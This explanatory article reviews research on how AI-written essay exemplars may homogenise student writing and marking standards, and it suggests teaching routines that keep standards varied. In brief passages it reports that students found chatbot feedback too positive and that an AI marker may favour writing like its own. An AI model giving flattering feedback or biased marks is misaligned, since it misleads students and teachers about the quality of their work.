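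The experiment had 1,155 human participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations contained only people. In the other half, three of the eight players in the first generation were small neural networks (not chatbots) that had trained on the task and found the best strategy.

Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them, and tried the same network themselves. Then they played new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from those games.

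In the first generation of learners, 90% chose a machine to learn from. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people kept using the machine's strategy in every later generation, even though the machines were gone. In the other six, at least one person learned it but the population later lost it. Among the 600 people in human-only populations, one found the strategy unaided, and four others then learned it from that person.

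The mixed populations scored about 405 points higher in the first generation of learners and still about 229 higher in the last. Every network was new, so players couldn't have succeeded by memorising a route. About 30% to 50% of people in these populations, depending on the generation, also described the strategy in writing, which suggests that many of them understood it.

By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations had learned from someone whose line of teachers led back to a machine, so on a strict measure, the machines' influence was total. Yet people were better off, and they were free to abandon the strategy if they found a better one. A standard that came from AI is therefore not necessarily harmful or locked in.

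### When no score shows which example is better

The players could see who had done well. Scores came from the network and didn't depend on how many people used a strategy, so copying a high scorer was sensible. Brinkmann and colleagues also simulated learners who copied someone at random instead of the highest scorer. With random copying, adding machines to the first generation no longer let the population adopt and keep strategies that were hard to discover.

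A student who asks a chatbot for a top-grade essay usually gets no score with it, only an implied assurance that it deserves a top grade. She will still choose which features to copy, but students tend to judge structure more easily than ideas. A convention could therefore spread because it looks tidy, even if it doesn't improve the argument.

Adding a score helps only if the score measures the right thing. An AI marker may give higher marks to writing like its own, and human markers may come to expect what they usually read. A form might then earn more points because many people use it, whereas a bad strategy in the puzzle earned few points however many people used it.

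Essay conventions may also be easier to pass on than the puzzle's strategy. Six mixed populations lost that strategy, even though it was clearly better, because it was hard to learn and went against people's instincts. "State your thesis first" is quick to teach. An arbitrary convention that is easy to follow could outlast a valuable skill that is hard to learn, such as recognising when the evidence doesn't support a clear thesis.

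The machines were present for only one generation, whereas chatbots offer each new class the same kind of example. A teacher who persuades one year's students to try other forms will have to start over with the next. But the influence of a chatbot's default also depends on the company that runs it. If the company changed the model to offer a wider range of essays, students everywhere might see the difference within weeks. A convention that survived in thousands of teachers' files and habits would take much longer to change.

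## Ways of using AI examples that keep standards open

A teacher can't change what a chatbot writes by default, but can keep it from being the only example a class sees. Some ways of doing this have been tested, though usually with short stories or lists of ideas instead of school essays. Others have only been proposed.

### Getting different examples from a model

The simplest method is to ask for several different answers, but in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, rewording a request raised measured diversity without clearly adding new ideas. A more elaborate method is to have the model write as several different people.

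*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) builds on an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which people who received AI plot ideas wrote stories that were more alike than those of people who didn't. All the plot ideas came from one prompt. Wan and Kalman instead had an OpenAI model list ways writers differ, such as cultural background and thinking style, and combine random traits into ten personas. GPT-4o then wrote 30 three-sentence plots as each persona, all about an adventure on another planet.

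On a similarity scale where 100 means identical, pairs of plots averaged 91.0 across 30 plots from the original prompt, 87.4 when both came from the same persona, and 82.9 when they came from different personas. Personas may not explain all of the drop from 91.0. The original prompt ran 30 separate times on an older model, whereas each persona's plots came in a single list, which lets a model avoid repeating itself.

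Next, 97 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some could request one plot from the varied pool, some could request up to five, and the rest got none. Stories by people who could request plots were no more alike than stories by people who couldn't. Wan and Kalman call this a proof of concept because the sample was small. Still, the 95% intervals implied by their figures exclude a rise in similarity as large as the one Doshi and Hauser found. The more serious limitation is that nobody received plots from the original prompt, so the experiment can't show that the personas kept the stories from becoming more alike.

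Personas can also turn into caricatures. The most distinctive was Carlos from the Caribbean, a comedy lover whose plots featured balloon animals, and the least distinctive was Elena from North America. For essays, varying the writer's approach may work better than varying the nationality. For example, a prompt could ask for one writer who argues from a single case and another who starts with the opposing view. No study here tested personas on essays, and a persona may change an essay's jokes and examples without changing its plan.

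### Where a person's contribution counts most

Teachers who use AI exemplars usually check and correct them. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* suggests that teachers would add more variety by planning the exemplars themselves. In its experiments, GPT-4 Turbo planned and drafted short stories, then reviewed and revised them twice. In some versions, people took over one of these tasks. The table shows the diversity of the stories, measured as 1 minus their average similarity to other stories from the same prompt.

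| What people did | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all AI) | 0.19 |
| Reviewed the drafts | 0.21 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.28 |
| Wrote the plan | 0.36 |
| Revised the drafts | 0.40 |
| Everything (no AI) | 0.53 |

People who only commented on AI drafts made almost no difference, apparently because the AI revisers rarely acted on the comments. The Emanuel teacher's further prompting was similar, though the teacher also made corrections directly. People who revised the text themselves added the most variety, but their stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four mixed versions, though that difference could be due to chance. Stories based on human plans closed about half the gap in variety between all-AI and all-human stories, and readers rated them about as highly as the all-AI ones.

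However, a different person planned each story, so one teacher who writes three plans will probably get less variety than three teachers who write one each.

Graded human work can add variety that doesn't depend on prompting. Wood's *Cultivating Evaluative Judgement through Learner-Orchestrated Feedback* examines academic writing classes at a South Korean university between 2018 and 2022. Students compared their work with exemplars and classmates' drafts, and read the teacher's comments on those drafts. They said the comments helped them understand how the teacher applied the standards. The evidence comes from surveys, interviews and reflective writing, so it shows what students found useful, not whether their writing improved. Still, it is a reason to keep old scripts together with the marker's comments, which AI exemplars don't come with.

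### Drafting first and comparing afterwards

In *ACTIVE FEEDBACK Toolkit*, Nicol sets out a three-step routine in which students do some work, compare it with something else, and make explicit what they learned, for instance by writing it down or updating their work. The lecturer chooses the task, the comparison material and the questions, and decides what students do with their answers. In an essay exercise like the one on the accounting course, students write down how their essay differs from each of the others, what they learned from the difference, and how they would improve their own.

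Teachers can also use the questions to have students criticize the comparison material. In one of Nicol's examples, students look for the limitations of a published model as well as ways to improve their own application of it. A teacher could do the same with an AI essay by asking students which of its choices they would reject.

Nicol recommends that some exemplars be on a different topic from the student's, partly to discourage plagiarism and partly because students then focus on structure rather than content. That is good advice if the exemplars differ in structure. If they all follow a chatbot's usual plan, students will have even more reason to think that plan is what makes an essay good.

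eCampusOntario's *What to Do About Assessment?* uses a ChatGPT essay only as a later, extra comparison beside a vetted source. It describes the essay as something on the topic "that might exist in the world", not as an exemplar. So when the ChatGPT essay differs from the student's, she has to consult the source before deciding which is better, and sometimes it will be her own.

Bell's *Active feedback using Chat GPT* describes a related approach, tried with final-year business students at the University of Bristol in 2023/24. Possible comparison materials included a rubric, an exemplar on another topic and a ChatGPT essay. Students also asked chatbots for feedback but found it too positive, which makes it a poor substitute for the vetted source.

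*AI can help learners think like examiners, if we use it properly* (Ayokunle, 2026) describes a similar routine for T Levels, technical qualifications that students in England take after the age of 16. Finance students at a London college were writing descriptive answers to questions that required evaluation. Over half a term, they first answered a question alone, then asked ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot to assess the answer as an examiner would. They also asked for a model answer in the top band, analysed how it differed from their own, and tried another question.

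Ayokunle noticed that students structured their answers better and used more evidence from the case study. There was no comparison class, and a half-term of practice might have helped anyway. Unlike Nicol's version, Ayokunle's treats the AI answer as a sample of the top band, and the sample prompt doesn't supply a mark scheme. The teacher wanted more structured answers, but the same improvement could appear if the whole class had adopted the chatbot's structure. Better structure may be worth that risk for a nine-mark exam question.

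### What experiments on timing show

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of having people think of their own ideas before using AI. They asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others could use it only after saving three ideas of their own.

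| | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the AI's ideas (the paper's own scale) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Feeling of ownership, out of 7 | 3.97 | 4.99 |
| Confidence in own creativity, out of 7 | 4.63 | 5.30 |
| Time on the task | 9 min 35 s | 11 min 51 s |

The lower overlap is partly a result of the design, since people who had to save three ideas before seeing the AI's could hardly have copied those three from it. The variety of each person's ideas didn't differ significantly between the groups. Qin and colleagues didn't measure whether different people's ideas became more alike, or test anyone later without AI. Drafting first takes about two extra minutes and protects some of a person's own ideas, but this experiment can't show that it keeps a class's work varied.

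Drafting first may also improve what the AI contributes. In Denison University's *Characteristics of Good College-Level Writing* (2025), a teacher reports that students who prompted a chatbot with their own draft got much more useful output. The students chose how to prompt it, so those who drafted may have been better prepared to begin with.

A few minutes of planning probably isn't enough to keep stories varied if AI then writes the text. In the first experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, all 200 participants had up to five minutes to plan a short story before some got access to GPT-5 mini. The stories written with AI were still more alike than those written without it on most measures of meaning and style.

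### Rewarding originality

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* mainly tested whether rewards can counteract this. Besides the 200 story writers, 400 people wrote a sales pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. In both experiments, half of the participants had access to AI. Half of each group could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for technical quality, such as good organisation.

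Among people using AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches on six of seven embedding measures. In the story experiment, rewarded writers' work was also more varied on most measures, but the differences could be due to chance. In both experiments, AI-assisted work was less varied than work by people writing alone, even with the reward.

Editing reduced some kinds of similarity more than others. The AI's first full drafts of the stories were very alike in wording, and many opened with "I woke up". By the time people submitted their stories, the wording was about as varied as in stories written without AI. Similarity in meaning and style had shrunk but not disappeared. In the pitches, even the wording stayed more alike, perhaps because every writer had the same list of camera features and few words to spare. A teacher who looks for repeated phrases could therefore miss that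 a set of essays is similar in structure.

People rewarded for originality still used the AI but kept less of its text. In the typical pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the AI, compared with 87% when people were rewarded for quality. Story writers spent up to 50% longer on their prompts when rewarded for originality, but the extra time made little difference, so most of the added variety probably came from their own editing. People with more AI experience tended to keep more AI text, so there is little reason to expect practice alone to solve the problem.

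An AI judge rated the pitches slightly lower on technical quality when the reward was for originality. But weaker writing doesn't explain all the added variety, because pitches with the same quality score were also more varied under that reward.

The researchers suggest that teachers could write rubrics that reward originality and personal voice, a reasonable idea that they didn't test. Only the top quarter could win their originality bonus, while everyone who wrote well enough could earn the quality bonus, so some of the effect may come from competition. Markers using such a rubric would also need to agree on what is original, and the three readers of the Korean essays often didn't.

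### A second assistant, and a map of common answers

Another option is to change the help writers get. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed two short essays by each of 247 people. Some wrote alone, some got comments from either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and some got comments from both. When both models commented, each had its own role. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence.

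Essay quality rose by similar amounts with one assistant or two. The average similarity of ideas was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The rise with one assistant is statistically significant but tiny, and the difference between one and two isn't quite significant. The pair differed from the single assistant in both the number of models and their roles, so a teacher can't tell whether a single chatbot with two roles would do as well. More writers felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants.

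*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) presents an interface that shows writers which AI ideas are common. It asks a small open model the same question 12 times and places the answers on a map, with similar ones close together. A yellow zone marks where most answers fall. Writers can add their own draft to the map and use a slider to request text further from the zone.

In automated tests, the strong setting produced text that was 85% to 167% further from the model's typical answer than ordinary output was. This shows only that the slider works, since it is meant to move text away from that answer. In a separate study, 16 people rated text from the strong setting as more useful and coherent than ordinary output, but not significantly more original. They didn't write anything with the tool themselves, so it's unknown whether the map would make people's own work more varied.

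The most useful finding for teachers may be that some participants misread the map. Before anyone explained it, six of the 16 thought the yellow zone marked the best answers, and only four understood that it marked common ones. Khan and Wester recommend labels that clearly distinguish "common" from "good".

A teacher can make a rough version of this map without special software by asking a chatbot the same essay question in five new chats and listing what the essays share. If all five open with a thesis and end with a call for balance, the class can discuss whether the task requires either.

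### Checking a rubric against older work

Inoshita and colleagues point out that essays can improve in quality while becoming more alike in structure, and that scoring only quality can't detect the second change. A teacher who wants to accept several forms of essay therefore has to ask which good essays would lose marks under each criterion.

Of the two pupils who wrote about banning cars from a town centre, one opened with a verdict and the other with a shopkeeper and a child with asthma. The criterion "States a clear thesis in the first paragraph" penalises the second essay however good it is, while "Makes the writer's position clear by the end" allows both. If the first criterion came from a rubric drafted by a chatbot, as Nordmann's essay plan was, the teacher may never have decided that the thesis must come first.

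A second check is to re-mark old scripts with the new rubric. Suppose a school has ten essays from before ChatGPT, five that open with a thesis and five that reach one gradually, and both groups originally averaged 20 marks out of 25. A teacher removes the marks and scores the essays again. If the first group still averages 20 but the second drops to 17, with all three marks lost under "organisation", that criterion probably favours essays that open with a thesis. Ten scripts is a small sample, and any second marking will differ somewhat from the first, so a colleague should score them too before anyone rewrites the rubric.

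Markers could then reread a few of the same scripts, with their grades, before each round of marking. This fixed reference might stop their expectations from drifting towards whatever they have read most recently. No study covered here has tested whether this works as AI-polished work becomes more common. The grades on old scripts also reflect the tastes of the people who marked them, and a reference set that nobody revises could itself lock in a standard. The aim is for the standard to change only when the department decides to change it and records why.

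### Labelling an exemplar's source

A label keeps people from mistaking a chatbot's essay for the work of last year's best student. It may also make them read more critically, but this is less certain, and the evidence comes from quite different tasks. The Emanuel pupils' teacher thought they criticised an AI answer more freely than they would have criticised a classmate's. But teachers in Greece were less likely to correct a harsh mark that supposedly came from an AI. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, labels made little difference to the variety of ideas among people who saw many AI examples.

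These results suggest that people use an AI label to judge quality, and that their judgment depends on how good they think AI is at the task. As models improve, people may start to take "written by AI" as a recommendation. None of these studies compared what students copied from labelled and unlabelled exemplars, which would be a simple experiment to run in two parallel classes.

A label should probably include more than who wrote the text. It could read, "Written by ChatGPT from a teacher's plan, October 2026. Two teachers gave it 21 out of 25. Other structures earned the same mark." Pupils would then know where the standard came from and that they can use a different structure. The teacher could also have pupils rank the examples before revealing the labels, so that they first judge the writing itself.

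### Preparing exemplars for one essay

Suppose a teacher wants exemplars for a 600-word essay on whether the town should ban cars from its centre. The quick way is to ask a chatbot for a top-grade essay and check it, which might take 15 minutes. The table shows a slower way. The times are rough guesses, but the Emanuel teacher spent 20 minutes on two much shorter answers, which gives some idea of the scale.

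| Choice | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher plans an essay that opens with a thesis, and a colleague plans one that reaches its thesis gradually | 10 minutes each | Tested on short stories |
| A chatbot writes an essay from each plan, and the teacher corrects both | 20 minutes | Teachers' accounts only |
| The teacher adds two old student scripts with equal marks and different structures | 20 minutes | Students say such scripts help |
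| The colleague marks all four without knowing which are AI | 30 minutes | Proposal |
| The teacher labels each with its source and mark | 5 minutes | Proposal |
| Pupils write a draft before they see any of the four | 20 minutes of class time | Tested on lists of ideas |

Preparation takes 95 minutes, 55 for the teacher and 40 for the colleague. The third step will take longer if the school hasn't kept old scripts or needs the students' consent.

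The blind marking takes the most work, but it can change what the class sees. If the colleague gives the gradual AI essay 17 and the others about 21, the teacher shouldn't present it as equal to them. She could ask the chatbot for another version, or show the essay as an example of a 17. Presenting it as a top essay would teach pupils that the form matters more than the argument, and dropping it without a replacement would leave the old script as the only example of a gradual essay.

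A teacher with only 20 minutes could use one old script and one AI essay written from her own plan, with different structures. Pupils should still draft first, since that needs almost no preparation. Nicol notes that such materials can be reused with later classes, which would spread the 95 minutes over several years. Replacing one of the four essays each year would add a little work, but pupils across the school would be less likely to all learn to write the same essay.
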